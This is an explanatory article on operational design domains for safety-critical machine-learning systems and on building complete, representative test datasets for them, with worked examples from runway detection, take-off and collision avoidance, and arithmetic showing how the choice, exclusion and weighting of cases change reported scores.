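# Building test datasets that represent the operating conditions of a safety-critical machine-learning system

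## What an operational design domain is and what a test dataset has to show

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions under which a system's developers intend it to work safely. A test dataset is a collection of labelled cases, such as street photographs on which people have marked every pedestrian, that developers keep separate from the training data. Testers run the system on these cases and compare its answers with the labels. For a machine-learning system that steers a vehicle, guides an aircraft or reads medical images, the score forms a large part of the argument that the system is safe enough to use. The strength of that argument depends on how well a few thousand cases represent everything the system will meet within its ODD.

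### The domain on paper and the domain on the ground

The term comes from road vehicles. The engineering society SAE International (2021) defines an ODD in its standard J3016 as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or one of its features, is "specifically designed to function". These include weather, geography, time of day, and the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic or road. The developer writes the ODD and can make it narrow. One of SAE's examples is a driverless vehicle that works only inside a particular military base, only in daylight, and at no more than 25 mph. Another is a truck that fetches parts from a sea port and carries them by day along one fixed route to a distribution centre 30 miles away.

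The boundary can be less clear than those examples suggest. A motorway feature whose ODD requires clearly visible lane lines may continue through a short stretch of faded lines, using its map or the vehicle ahead as a guide, and ask the driver to take over only if the fading lasts. SAE International does not necessarily count the short stretch as leaving the ODD. A tester therefore cannot always tell from one photograph of faded lines whether the scene is within the ODD.

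The conditions in which a vehicle ends up working may also differ from those its developer specified. The term "target operational domain" comes from ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), international standard 34503, and means the real conditions a system will meet where its operator deploys it. ISO treats the ODD as a specification of the system and the target operational domain as a description of an environment, in which many systems may have to work. If a town put the military-base vehicle on its own streets, the target operational domain would include dusk, delivery vans and schoolchildren, whether or not the ODD covered them.

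Either the target domain or the ODD may be the wider one. ISO says that the target domain will often contain the ODD, but also that one can expect the ODD of any system working in the target domain to contain that domain. These remarks are consistent if the first describes what usually happens and the second describes what a buyer should demand. Where the target domain is wider, ISO calls for extra safety measures, such as a fallback manoeuvre when the vehicle leaves its ODD. A runtime monitor is a component that checks during operation whether the current input lies inside the ODD and triggers the fallback if it does not.

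### The domain of a learned component

Machine learning is usually used in only some parts of a vehicle or aircraft, and the conditions that matter to those parts differ from those that matter to the whole machine. In its concept paper on machine learning, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, therefore gives the whole system an "operational domain" and refines it into an ODD for each learned component. EASA's reason is that a description detailed enough for an aircraft is too coarse for engineers to work out which data to collect for a neural network, so the component's ODD has to list its parameters, with the range and distribution of each and any dependence between them.

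Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues work through an example in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*. They start from a flight envelope, the combinations of altitude and speed at which an aircraft may fly, and assign the take-off part of it to a learned component: speeds from zero to Mach 0.4 (four tenths of the speed of sound) and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. There are too few records of take-offs below sea level to train on, so the designers restrict the model inside the component to altitudes of zero and above. The surrounding software has to detect a take-off at, for example, minus 500 feet and send it to another function. A test dataset can therefore cover the model's whole domain and still not test the component below sea level.

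The written domain may also be wrong. Heavy cargo aircraft can exceed Mach 0.4 on take-off. If the requirements overlooked them, the component would encounter speeds in service that nobody had planned for, up to Mach 0.5 in the example. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), a paper from the German Aerospace Center, starts from the complaint that developers get no further guidance on how to define these domains.

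### Why the evidence is a rate

When ordinary software fails a test, a programmer finds the faulty line, corrects it and runs the test again. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, explains why this does not work for a neural network. Training sets many numerical parameters so that the network classifies as many of its training images correctly as possible, and nobody knows what any single parameter means. If the network mistakes a panda for a gibbon, there is no line to correct. The mistake also does not prove the network defective, since researchers can apparently always find some image that fools it, and one error in 10,000 cases might be acceptable. Testers can establish how often the system errs, but they need many cases to do so.

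Wiesbrock's claim that bug fixing is impossible is a little too strong. Developers who notice that failures cluster in certain conditions, such as wet streets at night, can collect more images of those conditions and retrain the network. However, retraining changes many parameters at once, so the network may start to fail on cases it used to get right. Identifying a cluster also still requires statistics, as does showing that the retrained network has improved.

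A rate counts every case equally, which makes it an awkward measure of safety. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2023) points out that machine learning normally gives each item of data the same weight, while safety engineers calculate risk as frequency multiplied by severity. A miss rate counts overlooking a pedestrian directly in front of the car the same as overlooking one behind a fence, although the first miss is more dangerous.

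### Completeness and representativeness

When the evidence is a rate over a set of cases, the rate is meaningful only if the set has certain properties, two of which matter throughout.

A dataset is complete if no relevant part of the ODD is missing from it. EASA adds that coverage must be sufficient, as defined by the developer's own data requirements. When coverage is given as a number, it is usually the share of conditions, or combinations of conditions, for which the dataset holds enough cases. A slice is a subset of cases that share a condition, such as all the night scenes.

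A dataset is representative when conditions occur in it in the same proportions as in operation. The vehicle-industry specification ISO/PAS 8800 requires the data to correspond to "the environment" but doesn't specify which environment. In *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025) found that some authors compare their data with the ODD and others with the target operational domain. The paper itself uses the overlap of the two. This is sensible for judging the system within the conditions it was designed for, but it gives no information about the part of the deployment that the ODD leaves out. The paper notes that the target domain is often broader than the ODD in practice.

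A dataset can be representative or complete without being both. For example, a university campus shuttle might spend 90 per cent of its working time in clear daylight, 9.9 per cent in clear darkness and 0.1 per cent in fog, all within its ODD. If a tester draws 500 images at random from its journeys, the sample will roughly match those proportions but has about a 61 per cent chance of containing no fog. Without fog, it is still roughly representative but incomplete. Random sampling would reliably cover all three conditions only if the sample were very large. A second tester who collects equal numbers of day, night and fog images has a complete dataset for these conditions, but an unweighted average over it gives fog a third of the weight, far more than its share of the shuttle's working time.

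Wiesbrock demands both properties, but neither can be fully achieved, because an ODD is written in words such as "rain" and "junction", while a network receives pixels. A description can name a pedestrian in a dark coat but cannot list every coat, fold and shadow. Abrecht and colleagues conclude that engineers cannot specify an ODD in arbitrary detail and that some gap between it and the collected data will always remain. They suggest recording in many real situations, so that the details missing from the ODD at least vary by chance.

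### How testers count hits and misses

Suppose a system screens photographs of the eye for disease. Among 1,000 people in the test, 100 have the disease and the system flags 90 of them. Its recall, which doctors call sensitivity, is the share of real positives that it finds:

recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives) = 90 / 100 = 90%

The miss rate is one minus recall, here 10 per cent. Of the 900 healthy people the system correctly clears 855. Its specificity is the share of real negatives that it reports as negative:

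specificity = true negatives / (true negatives + false positives) = 855 / 900 = 95%

Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is 94.5 per cent. This figure is easy to misread, because a program that declared everybody healthy would reach 90 per cent accuracy on the same people with a recall of zero.

Finding objects in a picture needs one more rule, because the system has to say where each object is. People draw a box around every pedestrian in the test image, the system draws its own boxes, and testers must decide which of them count as hits. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together:

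IoU = area of overlap / area of union

Intersection over union (IoU) runs from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for a perfect match. Testers set a threshold, often 0.5, and count a detection as correct if its IoU reaches that value. For example, if the labelled box around a pedestrian is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the predicted box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right, the overlap is 30 × 100 = 3,000 pixels, the union is 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,000 = 5,000 pixels, and the IoU is 0.6. This detection is correct at a threshold of 0.5, but at 0.7 it counts as both a missed pedestrian and a false alarm.

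This rule is strictest for small objects. For a distant pedestrian with a box only 12 pixels wide, the same 10-pixel error gives an IoU of 0.09. Specificity has no natural meaning in detection because nobody can count the places in a street where no pedestrian stands. Instead, testers usually report false alarms per image or precision (the share of the system's detections that are real).

### Edge cases, out-of-domain cases, outliers and bad records

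Sources use the terms for difficult cases inconsistently. An edge case lies at or near the boundary of the ODD but still inside it. For the vehicle on the military base, driving at exactly 25 mph is an edge case, and so are the last minutes of daylight. Kaakai and colleagues use the term this way, for a point where exactly one parameter takes an extreme permitted value. EASA instead defines an edge case as a situation in which some parameter takes a value that seldom occurs. The two definitions can classify the same case differently. A vehicle with a limit of 25 mph may spend most of its day at that speed, and a deer on the main road at noon is rare without being near any limit. It is clearer to call the deer a rare case. The developer has promised that the system can handle both edge cases and rare cases within the ODD.

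An out-of-domain case lies outside the ODD, such as the same vehicle after dark. How a case is classified depends on whether the domain is that of the model or of the component around it. In the take-off example, a speed of Mach 0.1 at sea level is on the boundary of the model's domain but is an ordinary case inside the component's domain.

"Outlier" is the most likely of these words to mislead. EASA and Kaakai and colleagues both use it for data outside the ODD. In everyday statistics it means a value far from most of the data, and such a value may lie well inside the ODD. An engineer who deletes statistical outliers can therefore delete the rare conditions that the system has to handle. EASA lists the removal of "presupposed outliers" as one way errors get into a dataset.

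A poor-quality record has a defect such as blur, glare, a missing reading or a wrong label. The defect alone does not determine whether the case lies inside the ODD. Kaakai and colleagues list brightness, contrast and blur among the parameters that can define a camera system's domain, and they allow a domain to include worn or failed sensors. If rain blurs a camera's images and the ODD includes rain, blurred images are normal inputs for the system.

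Correcting an error that someone introduced after the data was recorded, however, doesn't remove a real operating condition from the test. In the flight example, a scaling error turns an altitude of 20,000 feet into 2,000. The aircraft never flew in that condition, but the false reading falls inside the domain and looks like any other. Kaakai and colleagues call it an inlier.

Sometimes a record is valid but the ODD leaves out a relevant parameter. An ODD that lists altitude and speed but omits air temperature will include a take-off in unusually warm air, and the model may then respond as if the aircraft were flying at a different speed. Kaakai and colleagues call this a novelty. A runtime monitor that checks only the listed parameters will not detect it.

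### Whoever chooses the cases influences the score

In a hypothetical test, a system finds 90 of 100 labelled pedestrians, so its recall is 90 per cent. Twelve of the 100 are blurred, and the system misses eight of those. If the testers remove the blurred pedestrians as poor-quality data, the system has found 86 of the remaining 88, and recall rises to almost 98 per cent even though the system has not changed. Removing blurred pedestrians sounds like routine data cleaning, and a reader who sees only the final figure cannot tell that it was done.

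Removing cases is only one way to change a system's score. Wiesbrock describes two experienced testers who measure 94 and 86 per cent on the same system because they picked different mixes of cases, though neither did anything improper. A developer can also narrow the ODD so that difficult conditions never enter the dataset. This is honest if the operator then respects the limits, but misleading if the target operational domain stays as wide as before. EASA advises developers to fix their requirements before they choose a technique for checking representativeness, so that they do not justify the result afterwards. That helps, but the developer whose system is under test usually sets the requirements.

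## Turning a description of the domain into requirements on data

An ODD for an automatic landing system might say that the aircraft approaches a marked runway in clear daylight. The dataset for that system is a folder of image files, which have no field for "approaches a marked runway". Before testers can judge whether the folder is complete or representative, someone has to replace each phrase of the ODD with a property they can check on every record, such as a distance in metres or a width in pixels.

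Regulators also ask for this translation. EASA's objective DA-03, quoted in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, requires developers to trace the parameters of the learned component's ODD to those of the whole system. SAE International and EUROCAE, the European body for aviation equipment standards, are writing an industry standard, ED-324, that is meant to supply more of the process. Their presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication, but EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still lists the standard as under development, so the existing worked examples follow drafts of it.

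### From a landing approach to a picture of a runway

One of the fullest examples is LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection), an open dataset of mostly synthetic runway images. It serves a landing system with a camera in the aircraft's nose. A neural network draws a box around the runway, a second stage finds the runway's four corners, and conventional software calculates the aircraft's position from the corners. In *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024) describe how they built the dataset for the first stage.

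They start with the whole system and define an approach cone by limits on six numbers. The aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles (about 150 metres to 5.6 kilometres) from its aiming point on the runway. Its path must slope down at 2.2 to 3.8 degrees and lie within 4 degrees of the runway's centre line. The aircraft's yaw and roll must be within 10 degrees either way, and its pitch must be between level and 8 degrees nose-down. The system must permit a landing whenever all six values are within their limits.

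Cappi and colleagues then narrowed this domain several times. They allowed only scenes in which the aircraft is inside the cone of a single runway, because an object detector can hardly determine which of two parallel runways the aircraft should land on. The runway also had to be fully visible and to carry a "piano", the pattern of stripes near its start. They excluded clouds, rain and darkness because Google Earth Studio, the program that produced their images, could not render bad weather or realistic nights.

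The last restriction differs from the others because it comes from a limit of the test tool. This is legitimate if the people who decide when a pilot may switch the system on know about it, and Cappi and colleagues do include the restriction in the system's ODD. They later added Microsoft Flight Simulator, which can render weather, and call the restriction obsolete. The new tool removes the reason for the restriction, but that alone does not justify lifting it. The quality checks they report all concern clear daylight, and images of rain would need separate checks.

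For the network, the domain at this point is the infinite set of images that a camera could record during such landings. Cappi and colleagues call that description unexploitable, and they use geometry to make it more specific. The size of an object in a picture follows from its distance:

width in pixels = focal length in pixels × width in metres / distance in metres

*LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026), the second version of the dataset, uses pictures 1,024 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view, which gives a focal length of 512 / tan 30° ≈ 887 pixels. A runway 45 metres wide then appears about 7 pixels wide at 6,000 metres and about 143 pixels wide at 280 metres. The limit on distance therefore becomes a limit on the size of the labelled box, which anybody can check in the file. The pitch limits likewise keep the runway away from the top and bottom edges of the picture.

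Weather is harder to convert. Cappi and colleagues suggest representing it by image contrast and brightness. The ranges of these values should cover all the weather in the ODD, and their distributions may differ between places such as Toulouse and Montreal. They ask for a rationale for each such conversion, since no formula like the one above connects mist to contrast.

They also asked which features people use to recognise a runway. Its four-sided outline, its sharp border with the ground and its main markings are "primary concepts", meaning that an object lacking any of them is not a runway. Control towers, taxiways and tyre marks help, but a runway need not have them. The colour of the vegetation and the presence of buildings or water should make no difference. The last group contains signs that the object is something else, such as the cars and central divider of a motorway.

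Given this sorting, a test set needs runways without tyre marks, runways in grass, snow and sand, and some motorways. The sorting also depends on distance, because from several kilometres away the markings may be invisible and a motorway can look much like a runway.

### What the checks on LARD established

Cappi and colleagues wrote four data quality requirements: the source of the images must suit the purpose, the data must be complete, they must be representative, and the labels must be accurate. The table shows how some phrases in the ODD lead to the checks.

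| Condition in the ODD | Property of the record | Check by Cappi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft inside the cone | Position stored with each synthetic image | Three-dimensional plots of all positions in the training and test sets |
| Distance within limits | Distance for synthetic images, time to landing for real ones | Comparison of the shapes of the two distributions |
| Yaw, pitch and roll within limits | Position of the runway's centre in the picture | Plot of the centres for training, test and real images |
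| Runway fully visible | Four corner points in the picture | No hidden corners in synthetic images, possible ones in real images |
| Clear daylight | Settings of the rendering program | None needed while the program renders nothing else |

The requirement for accurate labels can only be met with accurate runway coordinates, because the generator labels each picture automatically by using the positions of the aircraft and the runway to project the runway's corners onto it. Bougacha and colleagues later found that the open database of runway corners was usually a few metres out, and that different image providers place the same runway in slightly different spots. They had to correct the coordinates separately for each provider.

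Cappi and colleagues' evidence for completeness consists of plots showing that the positions fill the cone and that the airports are spread around the world. They give no coverage score or pass mark.

Representativeness is the weakest of their checks. Their definition requires the distribution of each parameter to match a specified distribution. They assumed that the test set represents the ODD faithfully and compared the training set with it, rather than specifying a distribution. A safety evaluation needs proof that the test set is representative. The training and test sets agreed fairly well, which is unsurprising because most of both came from one generator. The comparison still helped find gaps. There were few images with very large boxes, which come from the last moments before landing. In the real footage, the runway sat lower and further right than in the synthetic images, apparently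 because of where the cameras were mounted in the cockpit.

Cappi and colleagues did not check whether rendered runways can stand in for photographed ones, and they leave that question to future work. So far, a score on the synthetic test images shows only how well the system handles synthetic images.

### Redrawing the boundary

Bougacha and colleagues, who include several of the first version's authors, report that the way it sampled the cone produced unrealistic landings. Six separate ranges allow any combination of values, including ones that no pilot would fly. The new version ties some limits to distance. For example, the aircraft may roll by up to 30 degrees when it is more than 4.5 kilometres out, but only by up to 10 degrees in the last 2.5 kilometres. Within each of three distance segments, the generator still draws poses uniformly, which covers the ranges well but, unlike real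 traffic, makes steep banks as common as level flight.

The first version was also limited to airports with a single runway, although airports with two or more handle 80 per cent of commercial air traffic. For the second version, Bougacha and colleagues listed the 300 busiest airports in the world, then dropped 40 because the satellite pictures were too poor. Their plan implied roughly 150,000 images, of which about 110,000 passed quality control. Some of the rejected images were impossible, with the camera inside a hillside, and others showed runways whose markings were not visible in the imagery. Deleting the impossible images corrects an error of the generator, but dropping a busy airport removes a place where aircraft land every day, even though an aircraft's own camera would not have the satellite picture's defects.

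When an image shows several runways, it can be in the ODD for one runway but not for its neighbour, because the aircraft can be inside the cone of the first and just outside that of the second. Bougacha and colleagues therefore label each runway separately, as "In ODD" or as "Extended ODD" if some value exceeds its limit but stays within twice the limit.

That label determined which of two detectors looked better. One was trained only on in-domain runways, and the other on near-boundary runways as well. Both were scored by mean average precision, a number from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. In the figures below, a detection must have an IoU of at least 0.5 to count as correct.

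| Runways that count as correct answers | Trained on in-domain runways only | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|
| In-domain only (53,610) | 0.967 | 0.870 |
| In-domain and near-boundary (61,788) | 0.908 | 0.967 |

The ranking reverses because the two rules score the same detections differently. When a detector finds a near-boundary runway, the first rule counts it as a false alarm and the second counts it as a hit. Bougacha and colleagues propose a score that picks, after the detector has run, whichever set of near-boundary runways gives that detector its best result. The two detectors score almost the same on this measure (0.965 and 0.969). It makes comparisons between detectors more stable, but it is a poor basis for a safety claim because near-boundary runways that a detector misses can drop out of the count. For the detector trained only on in-domain runways, 3,546 of the 8,178 dropped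 out.

### Sorting the data that a component can meet

LARD's parameters are specific to one camera and one task. Kaakai and colleagues offer a scheme for any learned component in aviation, written as groundwork for the ED-324 standard. It groups parameters under the environment (temperature, rain, brightness), the operation (altitude, speed, angles) and the health of the system (worn parts, failed sensors). LARD's ODD covers operation with the approach cone and the environment with "clear daylight", but it has no entry for health. It does not specify whether the network should work with a dirty lens, so there is no basis for deciding whether the test set should include images taken through one.

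The scheme then sorts data by their relation to the ODD. Nominal data lie in its interior. Edge cases, outliers, inliers (erroneous values that look normal) and novelties (cases that reveal a missing parameter) are as defined earlier. Kaakai and colleagues add the corner case, where several parameters reach their limits together, and separate possible corner cases from impossible ones. In their take-off example, an aircraft standing still at 15,000 feet satisfies both limits but is impossible because there is no runway at that height.

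Corners, where every parameter is extreme at once, have to be constructed deliberately. LARD's six ranges have 2⁶ = 64 of them. Suppose a value counts as extreme when it lies in the outermost 1 per cent at either end of its range. A pose drawn uniformly at random then has about an 11 per cent chance of being extreme in at least one parameter, but only about six chances in a hundred billion of being extreme in all six. A hundred thousand random images will therefore contain many edge cases but almost certainly no corners. Someone who knows how aircraft fly has to decide which of the 64 corners are possible and have those images made.

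The categories also imply different duties. The model has to handle nominal data, edge cases and feasible corners correctly, so its test set needs all three. Data outside the model's domain but inside that of the surrounding component test whether the software around the model intercepts them. The best way to catch an inlier is to compare two independent sensors. A monitor that checks only the listed parameters misses novelties, so designers have to search more thoroughly for parameters. Kaakai and colleagues also want outliers found in testing or service to be analysed as possible evidence that the ODD is wrong. They acknowledge that support for the scheme rests largely on agreement within a standards committee, although engineers are trying it on several real applications.

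### Reading the domain off recorded data

The methods described so far depend on experts who can list the relevant parameters and their limits. Such a list may not exist for older systems, or where the parameters depend on one another in complicated ways. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) instead derives the ODD from recordings of conditions already accepted as belonging to it.

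They treat each recorded condition as a point xᵢ in a space with one dimension per parameter, and surround it with a bell-shaped function, the kernel. For any new condition x the kernel gives a local affinity, which is 1 at the recorded point and falls towards 0 with distance:

αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ (x − xᵢ)ᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ (x − xᵢ))

The matrix Σᵢ sets how far the influence of the point reaches in each dimension. The method calculates it from the distance to the nearest other recorded point, so that points in crowded regions reach further than isolated ones. The local values then combine into one affinity:

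α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

If a new condition x has local affinities of 0.6 and 0.5 to two recorded points and practically zero to all others, its overall affinity is α(x) = 1 − (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. The condition belongs to the derived ODD if α(x) is at least the membership threshold ζ.

The threshold ζ comes from a "false-exclusion budget", a documented limit ε on how often the derived ODD may reject a condition that belongs inside. Developers set aside n valid records, calculate their affinities and sort them from lowest to highest. The threshold is the affinity at position ε(n + 1), with the position rounded down. With 999 records and a budget of 10 per cent, it is the hundredth-lowest affinity. A future valid record then has at most a 10 per cent chance of falling below ζ, if it comes from the same source as the records set aside. In a synthetic test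 with five parameters and 1,000 points, a fixed threshold of 0.5, by contrast, would have admitted 86 per cent of the conditions outside the true domain.

Christensen and colleagues tested the method on two parts of an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose true ODD they knew. They had 622,110 recorded states for the part that gives vertical advice and 385,925 for the part that gives horizontal advice. They scored the derived domains on a million artificial conditions for each part, some inside the known ODD and some outside. More than 99 per cent of the conditions that the derived domains accepted were inside the known ODD. But at a budget of 10 per cent, the domains accepted only 59 per cent of the valid conditions for the vertical part and 46 per cent for the horizontal part.

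These figures do not contradict the budget, because the budget limits the rejection of future records that resemble past ones, and many of the artificial conditions never appeared in the recordings. In another experiment, they removed all records in which two aircraft were within 300 feet of each other in height and within 8 seconds of their closest approach. The method then placed 96 per cent of the conditions in that gap outside the domain, although nothing in its setup specified this. This is an excellent result if the gap represents a forbidden region. But if near-collisions are missing from the recordings only because they are rare, the method excludes the situations that a collision-avoidance system is meant to handle.

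Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that valid but unrecorded conditions fall outside the derived domain and that unsafe but recorded ones stay inside. They present the derived domain as one piece of evidence to be used alongside expert knowledge. If a developer draws test cases from the same recordings used to derive the ODD, the test set will look complete however narrow those recordings were.

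The method is more useful as a check on an ODD that experts wrote independently. If the written domain includes conditions that the derived one lacks, testers need more data for those conditions. If recorded conditions fall outside the written domain, either the records are wrong or the experts overlooked something, such as the heavy cargo aircraft that exceeded the take-off speed in Kaakai and colleagues' example.

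### Tracing in both directions

To make such comparisons routine, developers need to link every condition in the ODD to the records that show it, and every record back to a condition. Rabe's *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs* proposes writing the ODD as a set of scenarios, each made up of the vehicle under test, the other moving objects and the surroundings. A support function maps each scenario to the records that show it. The dataset is complete if every scenario has support, and the support is sufficient if every scenario has at least a minimum number of records.

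Rabe's workflow begins with a description of the domain in ordinary language, splits it into dimensions such as road type and weather, and turns these into a formal list of scenarios. Developers then compare an existing dataset with the dimensions, collect records for scenarios that lack them, and prune records that the domain does not need. The workflow is part of a plan for a doctoral thesis, and the planned trials on well-known driving datasets have not yet been done.

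Pruning needs care because a record without a scenario may be irrelevant, or it may show a condition that the ODD should include but doesn't. Automatic deletion would remove both kinds, including the evidence that the ODD is incomplete. It is safer to have a person review the unassigned records and write down the reason for removing each group. These notes would also help applicants explain how they selected their datasets, a question that EASA (2026) suggests authorities ask them.

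Tracing works only if two people would assign the same record to the same condition. *Specifying Operational Design Domain in Autonomous Driving for Comprehensive Data Evaluation* argues that existing definitions are often too ambiguous for anyone to confirm that a dataset contains the attributes they name. For example, Rabe proposes replacing "daylight" with a minimum illumination, such as 500 lux, which a sensor can measure and store with the image.

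### Conditions that matter to people and conditions that matter to networks

Even a precise and fully traced ODD may list the wrong things. Ryan and McDermid argue in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, a position paper from the University of York, that people describe a domain by what they find important or difficult, such as rain, fog and road layout, while a network computes with arrays of numbers. The conditions that change the network's output may not be on the list. In their example, a widely used detector labelled a painting on the wall of a building as a bus. In their view, more detail in the human description and more edge cases will "plug a few more holes" and may create false confidence. They would use the human description to design the system, then probe the trained network to find out where it actually works, and spend effort on the dangerous gaps.

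Ryan and McDermid also cite the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an automated car repeatedly changed its classification of a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. The case only partly supports their argument, because "pedestrian pushing a bicycle" is an entirely human category that an ordinary list of road users could have included.

LARD 2.0 provides better evidence. Bougacha and colleagues rendered the same landing scenarios with five programs and trained a detector on the images from each. The detector trained on images from the flight simulator X-Plane did well on X-Plane images and poorly on all the others. The images were equivalent under the ODD because they had the same airports, positions and fair weather. They differed in texture, lighting and how the programs draw a runway, none of which the ODD mentions. Although a rendering program is not an operating condition, a new camera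 or lens might alter images in comparable ways.

The best reply is that no analysis of the network can replace the human description, because an ODD is a commitment to the people who operate the system. A pilot can see whether it is raining but not whether an image resembles the training data in the respects that affect the network's output. Ryan and McDermid accept that someone would have to translate the network's domain back into real-world terms before safety engineers could use it, and they are unsure whether that is feasible. The translation could also change with every retraining, whereas the rules for pilots have to stay fixed for longer.

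A dataset that contains only human categories is still inadequate despite the reply, but the reply does suggest adding to those categories. *Using ontologies for dataset engineering in automotive AI applications* does this by including, in its structured description of driving scenes, features that become important when a neural network does the perceiving. Cappi and colleagues likewise suggest using explanation methods to find which parts of a picture led to a detection. If the colour of the grass turns out to matter, they treat that as a bias to remove.

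The metadata stored with each record therefore needs two sets of entries. One describes the ODD conditions in measurable terms, so that testers can decide whether the record belongs to the domain. The other describes the image and its origin: contrast, blur, size of the object in pixels, camera, lens, mounting position, and software version or rendering program. Testers can then compare failure rates across both sets. If Bougacha and colleagues had not recorded which program made each image, the weakness of the X-Plane detector would have appeared only as a lower average.

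When failures cluster around a recorded property that the ODD omits, the developer can vary that property in the training data, add it to the ODD as a limit, or hold it constant in the design, for example by approving only one camera. Storing such properties at the time of recording is useful because some are hard to recover later. LARD's real landing videos came from YouTube without the aircraft's distance from the runway, so Cappi and colleagues had to estimate it from the seconds left until touchdown.

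## How the mix and number of cases determine the score

Once every record carries its conditions, testers can calculate a score for each slice as well as one for the whole dataset. If the slices do not overlap and together contain every case, the overall score is their weighted average:

overall score = w₁ × s₁ + w₂ × s₂ + … + wₖ × sₖ

Here s₁ is the score on slice 1 and w₁ is that slice's share of the cases, so the weights add up to 1. For recall, each weight is the slice's share of the positive cases only. If half the images in a test set show night scenes but only a tenth of the pedestrians appear in them, night scenes have a weight of one tenth in pedestrian recall.

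### One classifier, three scores

Wiesbrock illustrates the effect with a program that tells cats from dogs in photographs. It recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs, and its maker has promised a German customer 90 per cent accuracy. Two testers each check it on 1,000 photographs.

| Mix | Dogs | Cats | Accuracy | Promise of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tester who picks mostly cats | 100 | 900 | 94% | kept |
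| Tester who picks mostly dogs | 900 | 100 | 86% | broken |
| Germany, with about 3 dogs to 4 cats | 429 | 571 | 90.7% | kept |

The program is the same in every row. Its accuracy is 85 per cent plus 10 percentage points times the share of cats in the test set, so any tester who uses more than half cats will find that the program meets the promised accuracy.

Pai (2025) explains in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* where such a failure rate comes from. A trained network always gives the same answer for the same image, so it gets each possible image either always right or always wrong. Its probability of failure is the total frequency of the images it gets wrong. If those images become more common, the probability rises even though the network has not changed.

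A test set can be useful even if its mix of cases differs from the mix in operation. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the certification company TÜV Austria, describes a program that looks for scratches on metal parts, of which 80 per cent are blue and 20 per cent red. If testers draw parts at random, the program can reach 80 per cent accuracy even if it misjudges every red part. If they test equal numbers of each colour, 80 per cent accuracy means that it judges at least 60 per cent of the red parts correctly. The random sample estimates how much of the factory's output the program will judge correctly, but the balanced one is better at exposing a weakness on red parts.

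Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) show in *CUBICS* that an average can hide low recall in a rare condition. Their detector found 16,101 of the 24,650 people in the validation images of BDD100K, a dataset of real driving scenes, for a recall of 65.3 per cent. Recall was 65.0 per cent in clear daytime scenes, but in fog at dawn or dusk the detector found only 5 of 22 people, or 23 per cent. Those 22 people make up less than one in a thousand of the total, so they barely affect the average.

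### What exclusion does to recall

Removing cases changes the weights, so the same arithmetic gives the effect of exclusion. If testers remove a share q of the positives, then

R_all = (1 − q) × R_kept + q × R_removed

where R_all, R_kept and R_removed are the recall on all the positives, on those that stay and on those that go. Subtracting R_all from R_kept gives the change in the published figure:

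R_kept − R_all = q × (R_kept − R_removed)

In the earlier example of 100 pedestrians, testers removed the 12 who were blurred. Recall was 33.3 per cent on those 12 and 97.7 per cent on the rest. Removing them raised overall recall from 90 to 97.7 per cent, which is the blurred share multiplied by the difference in recall (0.12 × 64.4 = 7.7 points). The miss rate fell from 10 to 2.3 per cent, so an accident estimate based on it would be too low by a factor of more than four.

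Removing cases does not change the score if the system does equally well on the removed and the kept cases, as one would expect if the cases were removed at random. The score rises a lot when testers remove many cases and the system does much worse on them than on the rest. If they remove only a few, the score hardly changes, however badly the system did on them. Removing all 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk would raise the recall that Herd and colleagues measured by only 0.04 points, but it would leave no evidence about that condition.

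Removing cases lowers measured accuracy when they are easier than the others. If a tester drops the cats from the true German mix, accuracy changes by 0.571 × (85 − 95) = −5.7 points, to 85 per cent.

A reader who knows q, the share of positives removed, can work out how misleading a published recall figure might be. R_removed must lie between 0 and 1, so the recall on all positives is at least (1 − q) × R_kept and at most (1 − q) × R_kept + q. If a developer reports 95 per cent recall after removing 10 per cent of the positives, the recall on all positives lies between 85.5 and 95.5 per cent. The share of images removed cannot be used in place of q, because the removed images may contain more pedestrians, or more diseased eyes, than those kept.

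### Correcting a known imbalance

Testers who know the true mix can correct a score without collecting new data. They give every case a weight:

weight of a case = share of its slice in operation / share of its slice in the test

The tester with 100 dogs and 900 cats would count each dog 4.29 times and each cat 0.63 times. The 85 dogs and 855 cats that the program recognised then count as 364 and 543 out of 1,000, which gives a score of 90.7 per cent. The other tester gets the same score with different weights. Both testers need another source for the shares of dogs and cats in operation, such as official statistics or a structured description of the domain with a probability for each kind of situation, which Wiesbrock calls a probabilistically extended ontology.

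The correction makes the result less certain because it relies heavily on only 100 dogs. The standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is about 1.6 points, compared with 0.9 for 1,000 photographs drawn at random. With the same lopsided mix, the tester would need about three times as many photographs to match that precision.

Weighting also works for single cases. Suppose a fleet has recorded 10,000 scenes, 100 of them in fog. Testers take every foggy scene but pick each of the others with a probability of 5 per cent, which yields 495. The system fails on 20 foggy scenes and 5 others, a raw failure rate of 25/595 or 4.2 per cent. To undo the uneven selection, testers divide each failure by the probability with which they picked that scene:

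estimated failures = 20/1 + 5/0.05 = 120

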